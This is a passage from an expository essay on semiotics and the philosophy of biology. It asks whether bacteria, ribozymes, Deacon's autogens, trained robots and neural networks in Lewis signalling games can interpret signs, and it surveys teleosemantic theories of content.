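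The bacterium thus passes the test of history in a stronger sense than the thermostat, whose history only saves wear on the furnace. The bacterium's recent past and the present signal together indicate whether the cell is heading the right way, which neither would indicate alone. The bacterium also passes the test of benefit, because a cell that finds no food cannot grow or divide and eventually dies.

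The argument that *E. coli* can make errors rests on its attraction to chemicals it cannot use as food. It swims towards methylaspartate, which it cannot metabolise, because the molecule resembles aspartate closely enough to bind the same receptor. Julius Adler, who pioneered this research in the 1960s, also found that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. *The Semiosis of “Side Effects” in Genetic Interventions* similarly describes the bacterium as taking an artificial sweetener to stand for its food.

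A sceptic will say that the receptor detects molecules of a certain shape and the analogue has that shape, so nothing in the cell has malfunctioned. To call the response a mistake, we need a reason to say that it concerns food rather than shape. One possible reason, given by theories of selected function, is that cells with this receptor did well because the molecules that fitted it were usually nutritious.

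The robot's trip to the misplaced lamp is a similar case, since a signal that used to accompany something useful no longer does. The robot also discriminates, because it moves differently when the light is on the left than when it is on the right. The role of its history is less clear. Training shaped the network, but if the finished network has no memory, it responds to the same pattern of light in the same way every time. The bacterium was shaped by evolution and also continually compares the present with the last few seconds, though engineers could easily give the robot a memory too.

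It is less clear whether the response benefits the robot. Charging keeps the robot running, but training favoured the movements because they led to reward. If the designers had placed the reward at the top of a staircase, the same program would have produced a robot that drives to the stairs and falls down them.

### Could a single molecule pass?

Lehman, Bernhard and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical demonstration of environmental sensing in catalytic RNA*, made the tests of error and benefit more exact. Their example is an amoeba that follows a trail of chemicals towards the bacterium that released them. The amoeba eats the bacterium and not the trail, so the trail can mislead it. They hold that a response is an interpretation, rather than a direct response, when the sign is separate from the thing that matters. By this standard, a bacterium surrounded by aspartate is a borderline case.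 The aspartate it senses is itself food, but the molecules already on its receptors matter less than the richer supply further on.

They then consider an entity with two states, A and B, in an environment that is either favourable or unfavourable. A sign that usually but not always accompanies the favourable environment makes the entity switch from B to A. There are four possible payoffs:

| | Favourable environment | Unfavourable environment |
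|---|---|---|
| State A | O1 | O2 |
| State B | O3 | O4 |

Interpretation requires at least that O1 > O2, O1 > O3 and O4 > O2. The condition O4 > O2 means that an entity that mistakenly switches to A in the unfavourable environment does worse than if it had stayed in B. The highest of the four payoffs must also occur in the favourable environment, because otherwise it would be wrong to call that environment favourable.

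The researchers looked for this pattern in a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction as an enzyme does. This ribozyme, from the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*, needs metal ions to work. High magnesium was meant to be the favourable environment, calcium was the sign of it, and the rate of the reaction was the payoff. They compared the natural form with a variant whose five mutations allow it some activity in calcium alone. These are the average reactivities, in per cent, based on the first five minutes:

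| Condition | Natural form | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| O1: high magnesium, calcium | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| O2: low magnesium, calcium | 9.24 | 1.46 |
| O3: high magnesium, no calcium | 14.2 | 2.42 |
| O4: low magnesium, no calcium | 31.1 | 2.37 |

The variant meets all the conditions. The natural form did best in low magnesium without calcium, so low magnesium has to count as its favourable environment. With the columns swapped to reflect this, the natural form does not meet all the conditions.

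The evidence is thin. There were three replicates, and the variant's ordering was only marginally significant (p = 0.075). In a second assay, with more ribozyme than substrate, the natural form met every condition, while the variant was too inactive in low magnesium to measure. The researchers set that assay aside because they thought its conditions were unlike those in which such a trait would evolve.

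Better data would not remove the more basic difficulty. Calcium did not indicate magnesium in these test tubes, because the researchers added both. They claim only that the variant's properties could support interpretation in a suitable environment. They also chose to count a faster reaction as a payoff, but it is unclear why a faster reaction would be good for the molecule. *The Informational Substrate of Chemical Evolution* describes a stricter view among biosemioticians, that an enzyme's reaction can be part of an interpretation when it serves a cell's metabolism but not when it happens in a test tube. If that is right, we have to know what kind of system can benefit before we can say which systems interpret.

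### Deacon's autogen

Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to describe the simplest such system in a 2021 article on how molecules became signs. He begins by claiming that no property of a sign vehicle, the physical thing that serves as a sign, fixes what it refers to or even whether it is an icon, an index or a symbol. We call a portrait an icon because it resembles the sitter, but an art critic who recognises the style uses it as an index of the painter. A thermometer is usually an index of temperature, but it is an icon to someone who is reminded of a drinking straw. Everything resembles and correlates with countless other things, and only an interpreting process picks out one of these relations and uses it.

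Deacon applies this to genes. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication deals with how accurately a message can be reproduced, and Shannon deliberately left out what the message means. Deacon thinks biologists made the same omission without noticing when they began to treat the copying of DNA as the essence of life. A molecule is not about anything just because it copies itself. Some sequences get copied and others don't, and only an observer would call one outcome a success and the other an error.

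He therefore looks for a system that does more than copy. His invented example is the autogen, a kind of virus that needs no host. It works as follows:

1. Two catalysts each speed up a reaction that produces the other. If there are suitable raw materials (substrates) nearby, their numbers rise quickly. This is reciprocal catalysis.
2. One of the reactions also yields a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, as the proteins around a virus do.
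3. Shells form most readily where the by-product is concentrated, which is where the catalysts are, so a shell tends to enclose some of both catalysts. The substrate inside soon runs out and the reactions stop.
4. Something breaks the shell. If there is substrate outside, the spilled catalysts produce more catalysts and more shell material, and a new shell closes around them. If there is enough material left over, a second autogen forms.

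Either process would soon stop without the other, because catalysts drift apart in open water and shells grow only where there is a steady supply of their component molecules. Together, each maintains the conditions the other needs, and this arrangement survives even after new molecules have replaced all the old ones. Deacon concludes that the autogen maintains a boundary between itself and everything else, that it has a standard of success because repair can fail, and that it can interpret. A break in the shell is a sign of what is not self, and the rebuilding is the interpretant. The autogen has only one response, so it does not distinguish one kind of damage from another. Deacon calls this interpretation iconic because he considers likeness at this level to be simply a failure to distinguish.

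This simple autogen passes the test of benefit better than the ribozyme or the robot, but it does badly on the test of error. Its repair can fail if there is no substrate nearby, but that doesn't make it wrong about anything. To be wrong, it would have to respond to a break that wasn't there or mistake one kind of situation for another, and it can do neither.

Deacon's next version can do this. Its shell has sites that bind substrate molecules, and it weakens as more of them bind. It is therefore most likely to break open where there is plenty of material for rebuilding, and selection would favour lineages whose shells weaken at about the right concentration. The change in the shell's strength is now a sign of how suitable the surroundings are. Although Deacon does not discuss this, a molecule that fitted the sites but was useless as a substrate could make the shell open in the wrong place,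 and the catalysts would drift away, which would be fatal. This would be the same sort of mistake as the bacterium's.

The rest of the article is about how a molecule like RNA could come to carry information about other molecules. As an autogen acquires more kinds of molecule, the number of possible reactions among them grows much faster, and most of these waste material. Deacon borrows the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA and DNA, first carried energy, as ATP still does in cells. Energy-carrying molecules could damage a dormant autogen, but nucleotides linked into a chain are harmless, so chains could have begun as a form of storage.

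The order of nucleotides in such a chain is random at first, but it affects the chain's shape, and different catalysts stick to different shapes. Catalysts that end up side by side react with each other more often. Some sequences will therefore promote the useful reactions and suppress the wasteful ones, and autogens containing them will repair and reproduce themselves more successfully. Once the chain keeps the reactions in order, the catalysts no longer have to be selective, and better catalysts can replace them. The sequence now records which reactions keep the autogen going, in a material that those reactions leave unchanged, and Deacon says this is how one molecule comes to be about others.

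Deacon suggests asking how the chemistry of proteins came to be reflected in nucleic acids, rather than the usual question of how nucleic acids came to direct that chemistry. He calls his account a proof of principle and does not claim to have explained the genetic code. He also thinks the same progression recurs in living things. Matching shapes and physical links together carry information from DNA into proteins, which do not resemble DNA. Some of these proteins bind to DNA and control other genes. Duplicated genes for such proteins help lay out the segments of animal bodies.

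### The commentaries and Deacon's reply

Several commentators accepted the chemistry but objected to calling it interpretation. In *Semiotic and Physical Requirements on Emergent Autogenic System*, Joslyn (2021) says that the early autogens only copy themselves, and that reference begins when a code connects things with no properties in common. He also doubts that the properties of a sign vehicle matter as little as Deacon says, at least for icons. He points out that Deacon says almost nothing about what breaks the shell, although the cycle depends on it.

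Rączaszek-Leonardi (2021), in *Complementarity of Description and the Promise of Semiotics*, agrees that the structure of a message never reveals what the message is about, but adds that the structure is usually related to the process the message controls. For example, the order of elements in a message often matches the order of the events it directs. This suggests that examining the activity inside a neural network could help researchers study meaning, provided they also find out how the network uses that activity. She warns that most linguists and cognitive scientists would not recognise what Deacon calls reference and interpretation, and that the object of the autogen's signs remains under-defined.

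Froese (2021), in *To understand the origin of life we must first understand the role of normativity*, objects that the autogen sits inert until something outside breaks it, so it is hard to see how its activity is its own. In *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System* (2023), Deacon replies that seeds and spores are also inert, sometimes for years, yet nobody thinks a battery-powered toy is more alive than a dormant seed. In his view, what matters is the source of the constraints that direct energy into useful work, not the source of the energy. By that standard, it may well count against the robot that a training program set its weights, though not that its electricity comes from the mains.

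The seed is a good answer to the complaint about passivity, but only for some of Deacon's autogens. A seed typically germinates in response to moisture or warmth, which indicate that conditions are good for growth. The autogen whose shell weakens when substrate is plentiful responds in a similar way, but the simple autogen breaks without responding to any sign of good conditions.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan asked for a short, everyday explanation of what an interpretant is supposed to be. Deacon answers that the autogen responds to an existential threat. The object is the possibility that the system will cease to exist, the breach is a sign of this, and the repair is an interpretant because it counters the threat. In 2021, however, he described the breach as a sign of what is not self. The chemistry is the same under both descriptions and doesn't show which is correct. This is the same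 problem as with the robot's lamp, dock and glare, at a much smaller scale.

Deacon was firmer with commentators who defended RNA as the original carrier of information. The biologist David Haig wrote that RNA can store information and respond to the world, and John Stewart wrote that it acts in its own interests. Deacon replied that RNA does this only inside a cell or in an artificial setting that imitates one, and that biologists forget to mention this because it seems too obvious. He compared a copied molecule to a footprint in wet sand. The print corresponds to the foot, but a fly that lands on it does not interpret it as a sign that someone walked there.

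He admits that nobody has made a simple autogen and that his chemistry becomes more speculative beyond it. But he predicts that researchers will find something similar, perhaps in sea water or deep petroleum deposits, and suggests looking for virus-like protein shells without nucleotides. Finding one would show that the chemical cycle works, which few of his critics doubted, but it would not settle whether the cycle amounts to interpretation.

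### Codes without interpretation

The biologist Marcello Barbieri accepts that there is meaning in cells but denies that cells interpret anything. He resigned as editor of the journal *Biosemiotics* at the end of 2012 over this and related disagreements, and founded a separate field, code biology, with eleven colleagues. Zhou (2025), in *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation*, reviews the dispute and tries to end it.

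For Barbieri, a code is a set of rules that connects two independent kinds of thing and could have been different. Each connection needs something to make it, which he calls an adaptor. In the genetic code, the adaptors are transfer RNA molecules. One end of each matches a particular triplet of nucleotides, and the other carries a particular amino acid. The triplet's chemistry doesn't require that amino acid, so the pairing is a convention, though a natural rather than a social one. But copying DNA into RNA is not coding, because the shape of each nucleotide determines its partner.

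When a cell builds a protein, it follows this code automatically. Barbieri reserves the word "interpretation" for choosing between possible meanings according to context. He argues that this requires memory and the ability to draw conclusions from limited evidence, and therefore a brain. Deacon quotes Howard Pattee, a theorist whose work on molecular messages inspired his own, as saying similarly that the step from a nucleotide sequence to a folded protein leaves neither freedom nor need for an interpreter. Eco used much the same argument to keep cells below his threshold.

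Protein synthesis is Barbieri's strongest example, because a given triplet nearly always yields the same amino acid. Chemotaxis, the movement of *E. coli* towards attractants, fits his view less well. Whether a given concentration of aspartate prolongs a run depends on the concentration a few seconds earlier, so the cell has a modest form of memory and sensitivity to context without having a brain. Barbieri can answer that the cell infers nothing and still responds automatically, but then interpretation would require inference as well as memory and sensitivity to context.

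Zhou raises a different objection. A code sets a standard for which connections are correct, and Barbieri has not explained where that standard comes from. Barbieri says that the cell makes its code, as minds make cultural codes. If this means only that certain molecules reliably bring about certain others, it describes chemistry without supplying a standard. If it means that the cell gives the code its meaning, the cell seems to be interpreting after all. Natural selection might supply the standard instead, but Barbieri distinguishes natural conventions from natural selection, and Zhou doubts that selection can supply one without presupposing organisms that already have purposes.

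His own proposal is that autogens have what he calls operational interpretation. In an autogen, catalysis and shell-building restrict each other to the few paths that keep the autogen going. These restrictions are both a record of the autogen and the means of rebuilding it. In Zhou's version, the autogen is the object, its dynamic structure is the sign, and the rebuilt autogen is the interpretant. The process involves no brain and every step is ordinary chemistry, so he hopes Barbieri could accept the proposal.

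Barbieri rejected earlier attempts like this, saying that they find interpretation in cells only by redefining the word, and Zhou admits that Barbieri may say the same of this one. He would have a point, because Zhou's is the third account of which part of the cycle is the sign and which is the object, after two from Deacon. If the autogen itself interpreted something, we would expect the way it works to settle this, but so far the choice seems to be the theorist's. Still, some outcomes are better than others for the autogen without anybody having to decide so. That may be enough to answer Barbieri's problem about standards, even if nothing in the simplest autogen deserves to be called interpretation.

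### Peirce and Nöth on machines that follow rules

In 1887, Peirce discussed machines built by William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand that worked out the conclusions of logical arguments. He thought a machine would reach the right conclusion if its parts stood in the same relation as the things one is reasoning about. He was willing to call these devices reasoning machines. Yet he denied that a Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns from punched cards, produces an interpretant, just as he denied it of the thermometer connected to a heater.

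*Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded* (Nöth, 2008) uses Peirce's distinction between efficient and final causes to separate genuine sign use from what machines do. Efficient causes produce events one at a time, while final causes determine the general character of a result but not how it is reached. For example, someone who wants to spread an idea can do it by speech, letter or newspaper. The aim of spreading the idea is a final cause, and the printing press supplies only efficient causes. On this account, genuine sign use needs a final cause. A machine whose output follows entirely from its input has only efficient causes, so it carries out the steps of reasoning without interpreting anything, which Nöth calls quasi-semiosis.

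He makes a partial exception for signs inside the machine. When the man in Searle's room compares an incoming character with his cards, he recognises it by its likeness, which makes it an icon. When he rearranges characters as instructed, he is using indices. A computer does the same, but the objects of these signs are its own inputs and internal states, and nothing connects them to the outside world. The man lacks what Peirce called collateral observation, an earlier acquaintance with the things the characters denote.

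According to Nöth, robots that learn by trial and error are different because they deal directly with their surroundings and have no preprogrammed picture of the world. He finds "rudiments of semiosis" in them, partly because he thinks their inputs no longer fully determine their outputs.

However, whether a machine is deterministic doesn't seem to settle whether it interprets a signal. Connecting a thermostat to a random number generator would make it less predictable without bringing it any closer to interpreting the temperature. A machine with memory can also respond differently to the same input and still be deterministic. The trial-and-error robots are different because the results of their actions change how they respond in future. Peirce's idea of a final cause supports the same distinction, and one could test it. If someone blocks the lamp-following robot's usual route to the dock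 and it finds another, training has given it more than a fixed series of movements, though a wall-following reflex might also get it there.

*Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* draws a similar line for artificial cells. If a cell's behaviour is not plastic, its designer imposes any meaning its signals have, as with machines. The robot is plastic only while it is being trained. If training continues after someone moves the lamp, trips to the wrong end of the room earn no reward and the robot gradually stops making them, but if training has ended, it will go there every time. If only a system that can correct itself in this way really makes mistakes, a single bacterium might not qualify either. It has no obvious way of learning that methylaspartate isn't food, and the only correction may come from selection among its descendants.

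## How signals can acquire meaning through reinforcement

Eco held that a sign needs a convention, and people usually set up conventions by talking. If that were the only way, nothing trained without language could have signs of Eco's kind. The American philosopher David Lewis offered another way in *Convention* (1969). *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) recounts that Lewis wanted to defend the idea that meaning is conventional against W. V. Quine's attack, and that he started from Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea.

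Lewis described a game with two players. The sender sees which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get the same payoff if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise. The signals mean nothing at the outset. Lewis called the players' strategies a signalling system if the act is always right for the state. One example is Revere's code, in which one lantern meant land and two meant sea. The code counts as a convention because the reverse would have worked just as well, provided both players switched.

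Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and have common knowledge of their situation, which we can't expect of a bacterium or a small robot. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution or simple learning. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) asks whether signals can acquire information when the players only repeat what has worked.

### Learning a code with urns

In a version of this model in The Philosophers' Magazine, the British plan a whole series of invasions, some by land and some by sea. Suppose the two routes are equally likely. A lookout can hang one lantern or two, and a captain who sees only the lanterns guards either the road or the shore. The lookout has an urn for each route, and each urn starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". The captain has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked "road" and one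 marked "shore". A round goes like this:

1. A coin toss decides whether the British come by land or by sea.
2. The lookout draws a ball from the urn for that route and hangs the lanterns it indicates.
3. The captain draws a ball from the urn for that signal and guards the place it indicates.
4. Both put their balls back. If the captain guarded the right place, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they used. After a failure, nothing changes.

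In the first round, the captain has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the British come by sea, the lookout happens to hang one lantern, and the captain happens to guard the shore. The lookout's urn for sea now has two balls for one lantern and one ball for two lanterns. The captain's urn for one lantern has two balls for the shore and one ball for the road.

If the British come by sea again, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18. If they come by land, it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, because one lantern now tends to send the captain the wrong way. The average is 37/72, or 51.4%, so the players have gained very little. What they gain next depends on the second round:

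| Second round | Probability | Chance of success in the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Sea, one lantern, shore | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| Land, two lanterns, road | 12.5% | 55.6% |
| Land, one lantern, road | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| Sea, two lanterns, shore | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| Failure | 48.6% | 51.4% |

The first two rows fit the code that the first round started by accident, while the next two conflict with it and cancel the gain. But successes that fit are about twice as likely as successes that conflict. Once one lantern tends to bring the captain to the shore, hanging one lantern for a land invasion usually fails, so the lookout adds more balls for two lanterns to the land urn. Neither player has a plan, and *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) points out that players who learn this way need not even know they are in a communication game.

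### Where learning succeeds and where it stalls

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that in this simplest game the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1 with probability 1. Because the urns start equal, the two possible codes are equally likely to emerge.

The difficulty in the proof is that the game has other equilibria. If the lookout ignores the route and the captain ignores the lanterns, they succeed half the time and neither can do better by changing alone. To show that learning does not end there, take the lookout's balls as shares of all the balls in the lookout's two urns. Let *a* and *b* be the shares for one and two lanterns in the land urn, and *c* and *d* the same for the sea urn. The captain's urns mirror these numbers, since every success adds a matching ball on each side. Define Q = *ad* − *bc*, which is zero when both urns contain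 the same mixture. The chance of success is then

1/2 + Q² / 2D, where D = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*).

After the first success in the example, the shares are 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the formula gives 37/72 again. Any difference between the urns therefore improves the odds. Argiento and colleagues showed that on average the learning rule then pushes Q further from zero, while the randomness of the draws keeps it from settling at zero. They also had to rule out one route or signal ending up with a vanishing share of the balls. The theorem concerns the limit, so it gives no estimate of how long the players will take.

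Evolution can produce the same result. Skyrms considers a large population in which a strategy's share p(A) changes at the rate p(A)[U(A) − U], where U(A) is the strategy's average payoff and U is the average for the population. When senders and receivers form separate populations and each individual uses one of two opposite codes, there are five equilibria, but only the two signalling systems are stable.

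Both results depend on the routes being equally likely. Suppose the British come by sea nine times out of ten. A captain who always guards the shore succeeds 90% of the time without looking at the lanterns. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, learning sometimes ended this way. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes the same weakness in evolutionary models. An individual that acts on signals loses payoff whenever its partner sends the same signal in every state, so signalling may never spread.

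Learning can also stall when there are three states, three signals and three acts. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 as synonyms for state 3. The receiver has to guess after signal 1, and they succeed two thirds of the time. Reserving signal 3 for state 2 would solve the problem, but the receiver always responds to signal 3 with the act for state 3, so the sender fails whenever it tries this. The receiver has no reason to change either, because signal 3 never arrives in state 2. Argiento and colleagues saw such outcomes in simulations but suspected that the players might only be learning very slowly. Hu and colleagues then proved that, although the expected payoff rises on average, with some positive probability the players settle permanently on a code in which some signals are synonyms and others stand for more than one state.

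Skyrms also simulated larger arrangements, such as a chain in which an intermediary receives signals in one code and passes them on in another. Learning reached a signalling system in these simulations too, though there was no proof that it must. In the lamp-following robot, units near the sensors similarly pass activity to units near the motors, and training rewards both for the same result. The lamp isn't a sender, since it gains nothing when the robot reaches the dock, so if a code develops, it may be inside the network rather than between the robot and the lamp. Researchers still use the urns to study more elaborate codes, such as signals made of parts in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025).

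### Measuring the information in a signal

A signal carries information about a state, in Skyrms's sense, if the state's probability given the signal differs from its probability without it. He measures the change for each state as

log₂ [ p(state given signal) / p(state) ].

Before the first round, one lantern carries no information. After the single success in the example, the probability of a sea invasion given one lantern is 4/7, so the signal carries log₂(0.571/0.5), or about 0.19 bits, in favour of the sea. If the lookout's urns reach nine-to-one mixtures in opposite directions, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the signal carries log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. In a perfect code, the probability rises to 1 and the signal carries exactly 1 bit. The signal also lowers the probability of the other route. In the nine-to-one case, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of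 −2.32 bits. Skyrms treats the content of a signal as the full list of these changes, one for each state.

We can calculate a signal's information about acts in the same way. In a perfect code, one lantern gives 1 bit of information about where the British are and 1 bit about where the captain will go, so we can translate it as the report "they are coming by sea" or as the command "guard the shore". Lewis thought that the signal was a report if the captain deliberates about what to do, and a command if the lookout deliberates and the captain just obeys. Neither deliberates when drawing balls from an urn, so the model gives us no reason to prefer either translation. The same problem arises for the robot. A pattern of activity that occurs when the lamp is on the left and makes the robot turn left could describe the room ("lamp on the left") or just mean "turn left".

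Signals can also carry a lot of information without leading to useful action. If the captain always guards the shore when the British come by land, and the road when they come by sea, the captain is wrong every time, but the lanterns still carry 1 bit about the British route and 1 bit about the captain's action.

### Can a signal of this kind be false?

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, objects that Skyrms's theory leaves no room for misrepresentation. Suppose the lookout hangs one lantern for 90% of sea invasions and, by mistake, for 10% of land invasions. We would naturally call the signal false when the British come by land. But Skyrms's theory includes the lookout's mistakes in the signal's meaning, so one lantern means that sea is 90% likely and land 10% likely, which is correct given how the lookout behaves. Taking the signal to mean whatever it doesn't rule out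 has the same problem. A signal rules out a state only if the sender never sends it in that state, so the actual state is always among those left open.

Birch proposes that the content is the information the signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal, so one lantern means "sea" even though the lookout sometimes slips. Shea and colleagues keep Skyrms's informational content but add a second kind, functional content. Each player's baseline is its average payoff when the receiver does as well as it can without signals. A signal's functional content is the state or states in which acting on the signal gives both players more than their baselines and so keeps them using it. This content exists only at an equilibrium that selection or learning maintains, and only if the receiver responds differently to different signals. The lanterns therefore have no functional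 content in the first few rounds, although they already carry information, and they never acquire any if the captain always goes to the wrong place.

Shea and colleagues illustrate false content with a mating display. High-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes do, and a female who sees the display mates half the time. She gains by mating with a high-quality male and loses by mating with a low-quality one. A displaying male is equally likely to be high- or low-quality, so the display's informational content rules out neither. Its functional content is "high-quality male", because only mating with these males leaves both parties better off than their baselines. A low-quality male's display is therefore false, and if the female mates with him, he has deceived her.

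The definition gives a strange result for another example in the same article, in which the sender has only two signals for three states. The players share all payoffs, and the sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2. The receiver's response to signal 1 yields a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. A receiver that ignored the signals could average 4. The response exceeds that baseline only in state 1, so signal 1 means "state 1". The signal would then be false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, even though both players are doing as well as they can with two signals. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the signal would mean "state 1 or state 2" and would always be true. Shea and colleagues do not treat this example as one of false content, and they present their formula as provisional.

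So a signal can be false without language, but only relative to payoffs, and in the robot's case the designers chose the payoff. The models also fix in advance what a signal responds to, which was the question raised by the lamp, the dock and the glare. The lookout's urns are already labelled "land" and "sea", but the lookout might be responding to a cloud of dust or a row of masts, and the contents of the urns would be the same.

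### Codes invented by neural networks

Experiments with photographs remove some of these labels, because a network has to find its own way of telling pictures apart. In 2017, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had two networks play a version of Lewis's game. Both networks saw the same two pictures, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one symbol to the receiver, which saw the pictures in random order and had to pick the target. If it chose correctly, both networks got a reward of 1. In a harder version, the receiver saw different pictures of the same two kinds of thing. If the sender saw a beaver, for example, the receiver saw another beaver. This was meant to make the networks develop symbols for kinds.

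Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games with pictures of 463 kinds of thing and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. For every pair of pictures, they measured how similar the sender's two internal representations were, did the same for the receiver, and correlated the two sets of similarities. When the networks learned to communicate in the first game, this correlation was 0.98, but the correlation between each network's similarities and those in the original input was only 0.33. Two pictures of avocados that were similar in the input became dissimilar in both networks, while a picture of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone became almost identical.

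The researchers then replaced the pictures with random noise. The best networks from the first game still picked the right noise pattern 95% of the time, and the best from the harder game 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. They had evidently learned to use differences between images that were unrelated to the objects shown. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the sender was comparing the two pictures with each other, and that the symbols did not stand for stable properties of things.

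Their evidence for the comparison is weaker than their evidence that the networks don't need objects. They swapped the target and the other noise pattern, and found that the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. But a sender with many names for fixed properties would usually change its symbol too, because the target is now a different pattern. Keeping the target and changing only the other pattern would have been a better test. The codes must also have been partly related to kinds of thing, because networks trained on the harder game still succeeded 83% of the time with new pictures when sender and receiver saw different examples of the same kind, such as two different beavers.

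These results are a problem for Davidson's idea of triangulation, in which the cause that two creatures share fixes what their responses are about. The two networks respond to the same pictures, adjust to each other, and end up in almost perfect agreement, but they seem to agree on some low-level difference between images rather than on the animal a human observer would name. Lewis's game does show that a convention can arise without language, which greatly weakens Eco's requirement, but coordination with a partner is not by itself evidence that a signal refers to beavers.

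The way Bouchacourt and Baroni processed their photographs also weakens the claim that these networks had no help from language. They first passed each photograph through a network that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into categories named by people. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that such experiments usually rely on a fixed, pre-trained network, so their results concern how a code relates to that network's output, not how the players themselves see.

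More recent games make it harder to succeed by comparing two pictures. In one game in *CtD* (2026), the sender sees several targets that share a description, such as "red triangle", but never sees the wrong answers. It can't contrast the targets with them, so it has to send something that applies to all the targets. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) uses a population of agents instead of a fixed pair. The program picks two at random each round, and one has to name an object in a scene that both can see, so a code that only one partner understands will often fail.

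Success in either game would be better evidence that a code tracks objects or properties than success in Lazaridou's first game was. But the designers of *CtD* choose which descriptions the targets share, and the designers of the population game supply the lists of features that serve as its objects. If a symbol for "red" appears in a game that rewards grouping things by colour, the networks have learned it without being taught any words, but people decided beforehand that colour would matter.

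## Theories that derive meaning from function and learning

A heart that stops pumping blood has failed, although nobody designed it to pump. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. Animals still have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, not because of the noise. Many philosophers of biology therefore hold that a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait persisted.

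Teleosemantic theories apply this idea to internal states. If a state in an animal or a machine has the function of tracking something, it can fail to do so, and that failure is an error even if nobody reads the state. The drinks machine had no such standard of its own, and Hutto and Myin think that only social practices can supply one. But a state's history contains many causes and effects, and four well-known versions of the theory differ on which of them determine what the state is about.

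### Four accounts of content

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with indication. A state indicates something if, in normal conditions, it occurs only when that thing is present. Indication cannot be false, so Dretske had to explain how a state that merely indicates comes to represent. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he found the answer in learning. One of his examples is a blue jay that eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and leaves monarchs alone from then on. His account of such cases runs roughly like this:

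1. When the jay sees a monarch, its brain enters a state that indicates a foul-tasting insect.
2. The jay eats the insect and becomes ill.
3. Learning connects the brain state to avoidance, because of what the state indicates.
4. The state now has the function of indicating foul-tasting insects, and it misrepresents if a harmless lookalike sets it off.

The sight of a butterfly produces a brain state in the jay that triggers its retreat. That state leads to retreating rather than pecking because of its past connection with foul-tasting insects. Dretske thought that this made meaning a real cause of behaviour. He did not extend the account to inborn reflexes. What a state indicated in an animal's ancestors may explain why animals with that wiring exist, but the individual animal has the wiring because of its genes, whatever the state indicates.

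Ruth Millikan pays more attention to the mechanisms that use a state, which she calls its consumers. In *Biosemantics* (1989) she discusses beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers, who then dive. A nervous beaver may give many false alarms, so its slaps are poor evidence of danger. The slap still means danger, because diving helped beavers only when there was danger. In general, a state's content is the condition that must hold for its consumers to do their job in the way they did when selection favoured them.

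Karen Neander returned to the mechanisms that produce the state. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) she argues that sensory systems have the function of responding to particular things, which means entering a certain state because a particular cause is present. On her account, a basic sensory state represents whatever the system is supposed to respond to by entering that state. It can therefore represent only something that can cause it.

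Nicholas Shea, who helped to develop the idea of functional content in signalling games, starts from what the whole system achieves. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) he defines a task function as an outcome that a system reaches robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have stabilised that outcome, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. The system's states represent the world if it achieves the outcome by exploiting a correlation or a structural match between those states and the world. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, different cells are active in different places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. These cells can activate in sequence before the rat moves, which may help it to choose a route through a maze. If so, the rat is exploiting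 a match between the cells' connections and the maze's layout.

### Fly, food or speck

Philosophers usually compare these theories using the example of a frog. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. It will also snap at a lead pellet, and it can starve among dead flies because they do not move. Just before it snaps, some cells in its visual system become active. Their activity might represent a fly, food, or only a small, dark, moving thing.

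Jerry Fodor thought that appealing to natural selection could not settle which of these answers is right. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were edible flies, so a mechanism that caught one also caught the other. The usual reply uses a distinction that Elliott Sober illustrated with a children's toy. Balls fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since their colour does not affect whether they fall through.

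This helps to rule out "fly", because a nourishing beetle of the same size would have done just as well. It does not decide between "food" and "speck", because both properties have effects. The object's small size, dark color and movement activate the cells, and its nutrients keep the frog alive.

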